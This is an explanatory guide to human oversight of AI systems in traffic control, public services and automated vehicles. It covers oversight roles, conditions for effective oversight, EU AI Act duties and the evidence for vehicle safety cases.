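# Human oversight of AI in smart cities, homes and autonomous vehicles

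## What these systems do and what human oversight means

Human oversight of AI is the assigned work of monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce the risk of harm. AI systems now steer cars, score people who apply for public services, recommend traffic signal timings and run household devices, so the overseer may be a driver, an official, a control-room engineer or someone at home. Lawmakers have come to rely on this oversight. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires that people can effectively oversee the systems that the Act classes as high-risk. How much an overseer can do varies greatly between systems, as four cases show.

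### Four cases

A driver on a German motorway switches on a system that does all the driving in slow traffic, and looks away from the road. The maker designed the system for particular roads, speeds and weather, which engineers call its operational design domain. As the car nears the edge of that domain, the system alerts the driver to take over. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard behind much of the industry's vocabulary, calls this driver the "fallback-ready user", who need not watch the road but must respond to the alert and to a serious fault in the vehicle. Few such cars exist. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), BMW and Mercedes-Benz have sold the feature only in very limited numbers, BMW is discontinuing it in this year's 7 Series, and Mercedes will probably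 drop it too.

When a driverless taxi reaches a construction site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern, its software can ask a remote human agent which lane they close. This example comes from *Fleet response* (2024), the robotaxi company Waymo's account of its own practice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) adds that the software can use or reject the agent's answer, and that agents respond to requests without continuously monitoring any vehicle. About 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles.

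Suppose a city's traffic department buys a tool that recommends signal timings. One afternoon, it recommends eight more seconds of green for a main road. Before any signal changes, a traffic engineer compares the recommendation with what she knows of the junction, such as whether there is a school on the side street, and accepts, edits or discards it.

A city caseworker may also see a score beside an applicant's name. Poland's public employment offices used a similar system between 2014 and 2019. An algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories using data such as age, education and work history, and the category determined how much support each person got. Advisers could override the algorithm. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy authority for EU institutions, describes this system in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

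All four people are overseers, but they do very different jobs. The motorway driver may have only seconds to respond and needs only an ordinary licence. Waymo checks its agents' driving history and criminal record and tests their spatial recognition. An industry consortium, the AVSC (2026), has published a common baseline for training such staff, but companies adopt it voluntarily. The traffic engineer is a trained professional and can usually wait until the next day to decide. According to the EDPS, the Polish advisers had too little training and too many files.

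Their power also differs, and their titles do not always reflect it. The driver can take the wheel, but a Waymo agent cannot steer or brake. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only one specialised team, based in the United States, could move a stopped vehicle. When a Waymo taxi blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, a police officer got in and drove the taxi aside, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). The Polish advisers had formal authority over every case, yet some local managers discouraged or forbade them from using it.

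### Decision support and automated decisions

The signal tool and the caseworker's score are decision support, meaning the system supplies a recommendation, score or draft and a person formally decides. The motorway car and the taxi act on their own. The taxi reverses the roles in decision support, because a human agent gives advice and the software decides what to do with it. Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist, doubts that "advice" captures the agents' role. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that they are drivers "in a very real sense", though they don't operate the whole vehicle remotely. His point has some force, because an agent's wrong answer can put a car in the wrong place even when the software is driving.

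A decision that takes effect without anyone's substantive judgement is an automated decision, even if a person signs it. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the rating. The EDPS therefore recommends a presumption of automation, under which an organisation whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations should treat the system as if it were fully automated and design its safeguards accordingly.

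That seems the right default, though a reviewer's agreement with the tool is, alone, weak evidence of rubber-stamping. Either an excellent tool or an inattentive reviewer would produce a file full of accepted recommendations, so telling them apart requires knowing what the reviewer does when the tool is wrong.

Automation bias, the habit that turns support into automation, is the tendency to follow an automated output despite contrary evidence, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Experiments have found it even in experienced radiologists. It gets worse as systems improve. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out that when a system rarely fails, it is rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere, and that a long run without bad consequences can lead to what psychologists call "learned carelessness".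 People also make the opposite mistake and override correct outputs.

### The levels of driving automation

SAE International's standard scale for cars has six levels of automation, defined by who steers and controls speed, who watches the road and responds to events, and who takes over when something goes wrong. Taking over is called the fallback, and it may end in a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state a vehicle should reach when it cannot safely continue its trip.

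| Level | Name | What the system does while engaged | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | At most warns, or intervenes for a moment in an emergency | Drives throughout |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest of the driving and supervises |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed together | Watches the road, supervises, and takes over at once when necessary |
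| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Does all the driving within its operational design domain | Stays ready to take over on request or after an evident fault |
| 4 | High driving automation | Does all the driving and the fallback within its domain | Need not intervene; anyone on board is a passenger |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Does the same wherever a human driver could manage | Need not intervene; anyone on board is a passenger |

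The motorway car is at level 3 and the driverless taxi at level 4. Strictly, a level applies to the feature in use rather than to the whole car, which may offer a level 3 feature in traffic jams and only level 1 elsewhere. The levels are also based on what the designer expects of the person, not on what the person actually does, so someone who negligently stops watching the road at level 2 is still the driver.

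Vehicles with a high level of automation can still involve people. SAE International lists the remote assistant as a user role at levels 4 and 5. It is hard for outsiders to know how much work these assistants do. For its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies that run or develop automated vehicles in the United States how often remote workers step in, and every company refused to say.

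### In the loop, on the loop, and above it

A person is "in the loop" when each decision waits for that person's approval. The traffic engineer and the caseworker are in the loop. A person is "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while the person monitors it and can intervene. A driver using level 2 automation is on the loop, and so is a resident who monitors an automatic heating schedule and changes it when the house gets cold.

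The level 3 driver and the Waymo agent fit neither description well, because they neither approve each action nor watch continuously. They wait for the system to request help, and it sends no request if the software fails to detect that help is needed. The EDPS lists the belief that systems will hand over control in unusual situations among the common false assumptions about oversight, because software is often poor at detecting when it has reached its limits.

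People also oversee the system as a whole by looking for patterns across many decisions. An analyst with a year of files could discover that the scores run low for applicants from one district, which a caseworker who sees one file at a time could hardly do. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates "real-time" oversight of single outputs from "systemic" oversight, in which developers track performance and retrain or redesign the system, and "compliance" oversight, in which officers enforce legal and contractual duties. The people doing each kind of oversight need a way to report problems to one another, because a caseworker who notices the same odd score three times in a week can correct those three files but not the model.

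Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three aims an organisation can set for oversight. The least demanding is for a person to take over when the system fails or reaches its limits, as at level 3. Error detection is harder because the person has to notice that an output is inadequate and decide whether to override it, as the Polish advisers were supposed to do. The most demanding aim is for the person and system together to outperform either alone. An organisation that promises this but staffs only for a handover is promising too much.

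Accountability is distinct from oversight, which tries to prevent harm. It is a duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences, and it gives people who have been harmed recourse. The two affect each other, sometimes for the worse. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who feel accountable may pay closer attention, but that staff who must file a report after each override may stop overriding. Such a rule makes it easier to agree with the machine than to override it. Also requiring reasons in some of the cases where staff accept the machine's decision would at least remove that imbalance.

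### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what must be true of a person who can do that. They arrive at four conditions, and hold that an overseer is effective if and only if all four are met:

- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including which risks exist and what an intervention would do.
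- Self-control: the person can choose any of the available courses of action and follow it through, which takes attention and a clear head.
- Fitting intentions: the person actually wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone's interests.

The Polish advisers fell short in several ways at once, but any one gap is enough for oversight to fail. A caseworker might see a score that is wrong because the software has merged two people's records.

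A human reviewer can leave an applicant with the wrong result for several reasons. She may spot an error and click "override", only for the payment system to use the original score anyway. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option. Even with a working override, she may miss the error because the screen shows the score but not the records behind it. If she does have the records, she may be too exhausted to notice the mismatch on the ninetieth file of a long shift. And even if she is rested, informed and able to act, she may see the problem and move on because her office rewards only the number of files closed.

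Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax data against the income that welfare claimants had reported and issued debt notices where the figures differed. The EDPS judges that staff had, at least in theory, the power and understanding to override the notices. But managers had set volume targets, and many employees processed the notices without proper review. Whether employees have fitting intentions therefore depends as much on their employer as on their own character. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more motivating and satisfying oversight jobs could make good intentions more likely.

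The third condition, self-control, is the hardest to define. The EDPS restates it as "agency" and says people can exercise it only if they do not fear consequences from their employer when they override the system. Sterz and colleagues write mainly about attention and state of mind, and they count an option as real even if it is unattractive. On their wording, an adviser who dreads her manager's reaction arguably still has self-control. The EDPS's version is more useful for an organisation that wants its reviewers to speak up, because managers can act to reduce that fear.

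On this account, power, information and self-control also make a person morally responsible for an outcome, so someone who lacks one of them is a poor candidate for blame. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment whose participants seem to have felt something similar. Those who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to its crash, than those with a meaningful choice.

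Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" open in the four conditions, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different amounts of each. Gaube and colleagues judge effectiveness by results, specifically whether harms become less likely and less severe. An organisation needs both approaches, because it can use the conditions to identify a hopeless oversight job before anything goes wrong, but only results can show that a promising one works.

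### What "human-centred" asks for

The person overseeing an AI system often has less at stake than the people it affects. The job seeker, the pedestrian at the crossing and the patient in the ambulance have no screen and no override button. "Human-centred" is a loose term, but here it means that the system serves the purposes of the people it affects, and that those people can understand, contest and stop it.

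Someone has to decide whose purposes a system should serve. Eight more seconds of green may suit commuters but leave children waiting longer at the kerb. No amount of data can settle which matters more, so a person has to choose, preferably after hearing from both groups. The EDPS wants affected people to have a say while a system is being designed, and to receive explanations that let them understand, review and challenge its decisions afterwards. For the job seeker, that would mean learning which facts produced the category and being able to reach a person who can change it.

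Under SAE International's definitions, a level 3 system disengages as soon as its user asks. At level 4, the software may delay acting on a passenger's request, which can be sensible because a sudden stop in a fast lane can be dangerous. People outside the vehicle can't make that request and have to rely on what the operator has arranged for them. In Austin, they relied on a police officer who climbed in and drove the vehicle.

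## Deciding which decisions need a person, and in what role

Before a system goes live, an organisation should decide who will oversee each kind of decision it makes. Assigning oversight for a traffic system as a whole is too broad, because the same software may reroute cars around a closed road within seconds and propose a signal plan for next month, and a person can contribute something quite different to each.

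### Listing and rating the decisions

The list should include every decision that the system makes or shapes. A city's traffic software may choose diversions, recommend signal timings and rank the faults on an engineer's screen. The ranking is easy to leave off because it doesn't look like a decision, but an engineer who reads only the first page will miss the faults ranked lower. Omissions also belong on the list, because a benefits tool that selects doubtful applications for review also determines which ones nobody will look at.

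The organisation then rates each decision for severity, reversibility and the time available. Severity depends on how bad the worst plausible outcome is and how many people it would affect. A scoring rule that wrongly costs each of 20,000 claimants five euros a month takes 100,000 euros a month in total, although no single file looks alarming.

Whether a decision is reversible is best judged from the position of the person affected. A benefits office can restore a missing payment with one click, but that does not undo an eviction that happened in the meantime. Similarly, an engineer can withdraw a traffic signal plan in minutes, but that does not undo a collision the plan has already caused.

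These ratings suggest which role a person should have. If a decision's effects are severe or hard to reverse and there is time to think, a person should approve it before it takes effect. If waiting for approval would do harm, but someone could still step in, a person should monitor the system and be able to stop it. If nobody could step in quickly enough, the system has to act alone, and people should set its limits beforehand and study its record afterwards. For decisions with mild, reversible effects, checking a sample is usually enough.

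Some decisions have severe consequences but leave no time for a person to intervene. Naming an overseer for them because the stakes are high adds someone to blame without adding any protection. An organisation should not automate such a decision unless someone can show that the system handles it safely by itself.

### The time test

A person can prevent harm only if the time to notice a problem, understand it and act is shorter than the time until the harm:

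time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until harm

Both sides are measured from when the first sign of trouble reaches the overseer's screen or senses, so a late alarm leaves less time to act through no fault of the overseer. Gaube and colleagues likewise note that the delay between a cue and a possible failure limits what an overseer can do. The time to act must also include the time the action takes to work.

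A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second. If a child runs into the road 20 metres ahead, the car will reach the child in 1.4 seconds unless it brakes. It needs about 12 metres to stop on a dry road, so the brakes must come on within the first 8 metres, or about 0.6 seconds. Requiring a person to approve the braking could not help, because an attentive driver typically takes a second or more to see the child and press the pedal, and one who has looked away takes longer.

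The table applies the test to this case and three others. Except in the braking example, the times are rough guesses that an organisation should replace with its own measurements.

| Decision | What could go wrong | Time until harm | Time a person needs | Suitable role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Death or serious injury, which nobody can reverse | About 0.6 seconds to start braking | A second or more | The system brakes without waiting for anyone; engineers set its limits beforehand and study the records afterwards |
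| Diversion round a closed road | Queues, a delayed ambulance, a lorry at a low bridge; queues clear, but other harms may last | Minutes | A few minutes, given an alert and a camera view | An operator monitors the diversion and can cancel it; fixed rules protect unsuitable roads |
| New signal plan | Longer waits or a more dangerous crossing; the plan is easy to withdraw | None until the plan goes live | Hours or days | An engineer approves the plan first |
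| Benefits decision | Lost income, debt or eviction; the office can repay money but not always restore a home | Days or weeks | Minutes or hours for each file | A caseworker decides before any refusal or cut takes effect |

One decision can cause several harms, some of which leave less time for a person to intervene. When software diverts traffic, an operator has time to notice and deal with a growing queue on the diversion route, but a lorry might reach a low bridge on that route two minutes after being redirected. That is too soon for the operator to prevent a collision, so the software needs a rule that keeps tall vehicles off that road.

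The test depends on the time the overseer will really have on a busy day, with other work still coming in. In the benefits decision, weeks may go by before the applicant misses a rent payment, but a caseworker who must close 40 files in a seven-hour day has only about ten minutes for each. A file that takes 25 minutes to check properly therefore fails the test.

An organisation can sometimes redesign a decision so that it passes. It can hold a new signal plan for a day, try it at one junction first, or have a vehicle stop and wait for advice. But delay can also do harm. If a benefits office holds every decision for review, people who qualify wait longer for money they need, so it makes more sense to hold only refusals and cuts.

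Passing the test shows only that a person could prevent the harm. The person still needs the information, power, attention and motive to do it.

### Two layers and a repeating cycle

To plan for those needs, Gaube and colleagues divide the arrangement into a task layer and an oversight layer. The task layer contains the job, the AI system, anyone who uses the system for the job, and the rules and structures around them. The oversight layer contains the job of reducing risk, any tools that help with it, the people assigned to it, and an organisation that gives them time and clear responsibilities.

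The layers describe roles, and one person may hold a role in both. The traffic engineer uses the signal tool in her ordinary work and also oversees it whenever she rejects a recommendation. That is often sensible, since she knows the junctions. But she is also checking a tool that saves her work, which is a good reason to have somebody else look at the overall pattern.

Oversight then runs as a cycle. The overseer monitors the task, assesses the risk, decides whether to act, and intervenes if necessary. An intervention changes what happens in the task layer, and so what the overseer sees next. If the engineer shortens a green phase to help people at a crossing, she should then check whether the queue on the main road has grown.

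The length of this cycle differs between real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. The engineer may complete it several times in an afternoon, while an analyst looking for patterns might need a month of records.

Gaube and colleagues set out what each part of the cycle requires. For monitoring, the right information must be available, and the overseer must be able to detect the relevant part and must interpret it correctly. For intervention, she must be able to act, and a suitable action must be feasible at that moment. These requirements match the parts of the time test quite closely, which helps identify what to fix when a decision fails it. If an engineer is slow to notice a hidden cue, she may need a better alert, but a better alert won't shorten the delay if she has to telephone a manager for permission to act.

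The air traffic control example is the closest to a city control room. Aircraft can't stop in mid-air while a controller thinks, so controllers check the software's predictions continuously. Their supervisors can merge quiet sectors of airspace or split busy ones, which reduces risk by changing how much each controller has to watch. The example also includes a warning that oversight may fail if the controller and the supervisor are unsure who is responsible for what.

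### The template filled in for a signal-timing tool

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template at a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. Small teams of co-authors filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles revealed a risk that each of two official overseers would leave the problem to the other. The exercise tested whether the template is usable, so it is not evidence that oversight designed this way catches more errors.

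The entries below apply the template to the signal-timing tool described earlier, in an imaginary city. The task layer comes first.

| Part of the task layer | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Keep traffic moving and let people cross safely. Risks include crossing times that are too short, blocked ambulances and long waits on side streets. |
| AI system | Recommends green times from traffic counts, but cannot change a signal. Likely weak points are roadworks, faulty detectors and pedestrians whom the detectors miss. |
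| People | A traffic engineer uses the tool. Drivers, cyclists, bus passengers and pedestrians live with the result. |
| Organisation | The traffic department sets minimum crossing times that no recommendation may shorten, and allows no change without an engineer's approval. |

The oversight layer needs separate entries for each kind of oversight, because the people, tools and powers differ.

| | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
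|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Stop a bad timing before it does harm | Find patterns that no single recommendation reveals | Make sure the city and its supplier meet their legal and contractual duties |
| Tools | A screen with the current plan, the proposed plan and any detector faults | A dashboard of waiting times by street and type of user | A log that staff cannot alter |
| People and powers | The duty engineer can discard a recommendation or restore the old plan | An analyst can suspend the tool at any group of junctions | A compliance officer can demand a correction or stop the tool's use |
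| Organisation | A limit on recommendations per shift, and a named deputy | A monthly meeting with engineers and the supplier | A reporting line outside the traffic department |
| Monitor | Every recommendation, and the first hour after each change | Weekly and monthly trends | Complaints, incidents and a quarterly sample of records |
| Assess risk | Does any crossing, side street or ambulance route get worse? | Are waits growing near schools or in one district? | Has anyone broken a rule or missed a duty? |
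| Decide | Accept, edit or discard | Keep, limit or retrain the tool | Close the matter, order a correction or escalate it |
| Intervene | Change the timing or restore the old plan | Change the model, its limits or the staffing | Enforce the correction and check it |

Filling in the boxes can expose a gap that a general promise of "human oversight" would hide. Here, the duty engineer watches the first hour after each change. But if she approves a plan on Friday afternoon, it won't be tested by school-run traffic until Monday morning, when nobody is scheduled to watch. Once somebody has noticed this, the city could easily schedule another check for Monday or stop making changes on Fridays.

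The template is long, and completing it for every minor function would waste effort. Gaube and colleagues tell users to leave out layers and points that do not matter in their setting. A household, for example, doesn't need a compliance column for its heating schedule. An office that reviews individual decisions about people can also use the EDPS's checklist.

### Which systems EU law treats as high-risk

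The AI Act makes part of this work compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because its intended use is listed in Annex III. It can also be high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the product safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must undergo third-party assessment.

Annex III of the AI Act, which lists high-risk systems, covers AI used as a safety component in managing and operating road traffic and in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Commission says failures of these components could endanger lives and seriously disrupt social and economic activity. The Commission's *AI Act* overview also lists as high-risk some systems that affect access to essential public services, which may well include a tool that scores benefit claimants. Article 6(3) lets providers exclude certain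 listed systems from the high-risk category if their role is limited, such as performing a narrow procedural task, but never systems that profile people.

For infrastructure, much depends on what counts as a safety component. Under Article 3(14), a component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply that definition to products, including some used in the home. Software that makes a gas appliance burn more efficiently qualifies if its failure could produce carbon monoxide, but software that only adjusts heating to a household's habits does not qualify if the worst a failure could cause is a cold room or a higher bill. The Commission expects most smart home appliances to fall outside the definition, though it mentions door locks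 and child locks as possible exceptions.

A tool that only recommends ways to smooth traffic flow is not obviously a safety component, especially if an engineer reviews its recommendations and the minimum crossing time is fixed. A tool that detects people on a crossing and holds the traffic for them looks much more like one. A city should ask the supplier for a written classification with reasons, and should read it sceptically because the supplier has an interest in how the tool is classified.

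The supplier's description matters because classification depends heavily on the system's intended purpose. In the chapter on general principles, the European Commission warns that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not avoid a high-risk classification if the sales material promotes those uses. A deployer can also change the classification by using the system for a different purpose. If a city buys a general-purpose assistant to draft letters and then has it rank benefit claimants, the city may take on the legal duties of a provider.

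### What providers and deployers must do

Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Article 14(4), in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
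- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure

Most of the list concerns information and power, two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. It does little for the other two, self-control and fitting intentions. The item on automation bias is also limited, because a caseworker can know about the bias and still give in to it.

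Someone also has to work out what a safe state is before the stop button is needed, because shutting down a water pump may cut off a hospital's supply. If the time test has already ruled out human intervention, adding a button will not change that. Article 14(3) allows for these limits, since it requires measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

Article 26 puts the matching duty on deployers, who must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them in the role. The two articles depend on each other, because even an excellent override function from the supplier is of little use if managers tell staff not to use it, as happened to advisers in some Polish offices. To give overseers real authority, an organisation should put in writing what they may stop without asking anyone, and make sure their managers have read it.

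### Why cars follow a different route

Cars come under the AI Act mainly through vehicle approval, the process in which an authority checks a type of vehicle before its maker can sell it. The EU already had detailed laws for this, and the AI Act amends them instead of setting up a second approval system. Vehicle law is listed in Section B of Annex I. The European Commission explains that only Article 6(1), Articles 102 to 109 and Article 112 apply to systems under that section.

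Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act do not apply directly to vehicles. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, says that Articles 102 to 109 require the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. Ideas about oversight therefore reach carmakers through later vehicle rules.

The Commission gives lane assistance as an example of a possible safety component, because a fault could steer the car into a collision. Such a system could be legally high-risk without Article 14 applying to it directly, whereas a safety component in traffic lights would come under Annex III and the full set of duties. One compliance file may therefore not be enough for a city that runs both a traffic centre and a driverless shuttle.

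### The dates and the unfinished guidelines

The high-risk duties are not yet in force because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Annex III systems must comply from 2 December 2027, and systems that fall under Annex I's product laws from 2 August 2028. The law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) confirms both dates. Other law already applies, including Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts some fully automated decisions about people.

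Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. They published a standard on quality management that month, but most of the others were still in development. Organisations should not count on more time, because lawmakers chose fixed dates that do not depend on the standards, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out.

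A high-risk system already in use before the relevant date comes under the new duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the European Commission, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A council that installs a scoring tool in November 2027 could therefore wait well over two years before the law requires effective oversight of it. It would do better to write the requirements of Article 14 into the purchase contract, since adding an override or a usable log later may be expensive.

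The classification guidelines are also unfinished. The European Commission published a draft on 19 May 2026 and does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. It planned to adopt one by the end of the year, according to *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. The final text will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. National authorities will probably still follow it, so an organisation that departs from it should record why.

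### Canada's approach

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, requires federal departments to assess a system's likely impact and place it at one of four levels. The levels depend partly on how long the effects last and how easily someone can reverse them. A system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels.

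The AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems, but it mostly doesn't specify which decisions a person must make. One exception is remote biometric identification, where two competent people must normally confirm a match before the deployer acts on it.

Canada's rule is easier to apply and easier for citizens to understand. It suits administrative decisions, which can usually wait for a person, but not emergency braking. It covers only federal bodies, so a city would have to choose to adopt something similar. A rule that a human must make the final decision is also easy to satisfy on paper, since an official who has ten minutes for a file that needs 25 can still sign it.

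## Showing that the system is safe and predictable before relying on supervision

An overseer can catch some of a system's mistakes, but rarely enough to make an unsafe system safe. Suppose a car makes one error every 1,000 miles that will cause a crash unless someone steps in. If its overseer catches nine out of ten of these errors, the car will still crash about once every 10,000 miles. In *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), human drivers in four American urban areas had about one police-reported crash every 246,000 miles. For the car to match that rate, the overseer would have to catch about 99.6% of the errors.

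An overseer's attention also tends to fade as errors become rarer. In 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel. US investigators found that the software did not account for people crossing outside marked crossings. Uber was relying on the driver to cover that gap, but the investigators found that she had been looking at her phone.

A developer should show that the system is safe without an overseer, or with only the help that tests show an overseer can give.

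### From operating limits to monitoring

If a city plans to run driverless shuttles between its railway station and its hospital, the developer first defines the operational design domain, perhaps a single six-kilometre route, at up to 30 km/h, in no more than moderate rain. The shuttle must be able to detect when it reaches these limits. If it can't measure rain, it will keep driving through a downpour it wasn't designed to handle.

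A system is easier to test in a narrow domain, but the results apply only within that domain. Waymo's driverless cars stayed off freeways between 2021 and 2024, so their crash record from those years doesn't cover merging at freeway speed.

Next, the developer lists the hazards. Some begin with a fault, such as a failed brake. Others arise while every part is working properly, for example when low sun hides a cyclist from the camera.

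The developer should set acceptance criteria before it sees any results, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose criteria that the shuttle already meets. One criterion might cap the expected rate of injury crashes, and another might require a gap of at least 1.5 metres when passing a cyclist. Some criteria should cover particular groups, such as wheelchair users, because a good average can hide a danger to a small group.

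Testing an autonomous vehicle usually combines simulation, a closed track and public roads. In simulation, engineers can run thousands of versions of a child stepping out from behind a parked van. The results are unreliable if the simulated sensors detect more than the real ones, so the engineers should repeat some scenes on a track and compare the results. An independent tester should also keep some scenes secret, since a developer can tune software to pass tests it has already seen. Road trials reveal situations that nobody thought to simulate.

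The developer must also specify a minimal risk condition for each kind of failure. Stopping at once may be right if the shuttle loses its sensors, but not on a level crossing or across the hospital's ambulance entrance. Reaching the minimal risk condition can also be dangerous. In San Francisco in 2023, another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, but its software misjudged the type of collision and tried to pull over, dragging her along the road. Teoh and colleagues note that the dragging probably injured her further.

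China's new mandatory standard for level 3 and level 4 driving systems applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. If the driver of a level 3 car fails to take over, the car must be able to change lanes on its way to a minimal risk condition, rather than only make an emergency stop, according to the regulatory tracker GlobalAutoRegs.

After release, the developer checks whether the shuttle behaves on the road as the tests predicted. The developer should decide in advance what would make it suspend the service, such as two unexplained hard stops outside a school in one week. Software updates need fresh tests, because a change that improves the shuttle's turns could make its braking worse. Regulators have not settled how closely to check these updates. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that UN vehicle rules cover AI by auditing manufacturers' processes, without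 requiring re-approval of each model update. This would get repairs onto the road sooner, along with any new faults the audits failed to prevent.

The same steps suit a system that only gives advice. A city could run its signal-timing tool for two months without showing engineers the recommendations, then compare the recommendations with what the engineers chose and how the traffic flowed. The city would learn where the tool goes wrong before its advice influenced anyone.

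### Making the argument in a safety case

Developers of automated vehicles often bring this work together in a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm of that name, describes this as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. It consists of claims, the arguments for them and the supporting evidence. One small part of the shuttle's case might look like this:

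| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The shuttle will not hit a pedestrian who steps out if a careful driver could have stopped in time. |
| Argument | Throughout its domain, the shuttle detects pedestrians early enough, and its brakes respond quickly enough, to stop from 30 km/h. |
| Evidence | Detection results for adults, children and wheelchair users; stopping distances from the track; a comparison of simulated and real tests |
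| What would undermine the claim | Missed detections in low sun; longer stopping distances on wet leaves; a change of camera supplier |

The last row is easy to leave out, because the developer writes the safety case and wants it to succeed. In 2006, for example, an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

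An assessor should therefore be independent of the developer and able to order new tests. An assessor who can read only the evidence the developer chose to include may never learn about the low sun.

### What the engineering standards contribute

Four standards cover different parts of this work for road vehicles:

| Standard | What it covers | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems | A way to rate each hazard and decide how rigorous the engineering must be |
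| ISO 21448 | Hazards without a fault, where a function is inadequate for the situation or someone misuses it in a foreseeable way | A search for the conditions that trigger such hazards, including ones nobody has yet identified |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in vehicles | Guidance on training data, on testing learned models and on monitoring them in use |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for a whole autonomous product | Detailed lists of what the case should address, and independent assessment |

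ISO 26262 covers faults such as a broken camera cable. Engineers rate the resulting hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could happen, and how likely the driver or others are to avoid it. This last rating, called controllability, can depend on an unstated assumption that someone is supervising the vehicle. Engineers can justify less demanding safety work by assuming that a driver would correct a steering fault, but a driverless shuttle has nobody at the wheel to do so.

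ISO 21448 covers cases such as a camera that works perfectly but misses a cyclist in low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 covers one possible cause, which is that the training images included few cyclists at sunset. Under UL 4600, an assessor would check whether the safety case as a whole addressed low sun. Koopman, the specialist who questions Waymo's use of the word "advice", was the main author of UL 4600. The standard does not set a maximum crash rate, so a developer can't cite conformity with it as proof that a vehicle drives well.

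### Comparing Waymo's crashes with human drivers'

The most detailed independent comparison is a preprint by Teoh and colleagues, supported by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. It covers Waymo's driverless cars in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. The cars had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

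The hard part was deciding which crashes to count, because companies had to tell federal regulators about even very minor contact, whereas people often don't report scrapes to anyone. The three researchers read accounts of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, 64 of which involved a Waymo car with no driver.

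The result depends heavily on those judgements. Waymo's driverless cars were in 372 of the 736 crashes, and counting them all would give 7.4 crashes per million miles, well above the human rate. Counting only the 25 that the researchers rated a clear "yes" would give 0.5, which is 88% below the human rate. Including every "maybe" was a reasonable middle course, and it made Waymo look worse than the stricter count would have.

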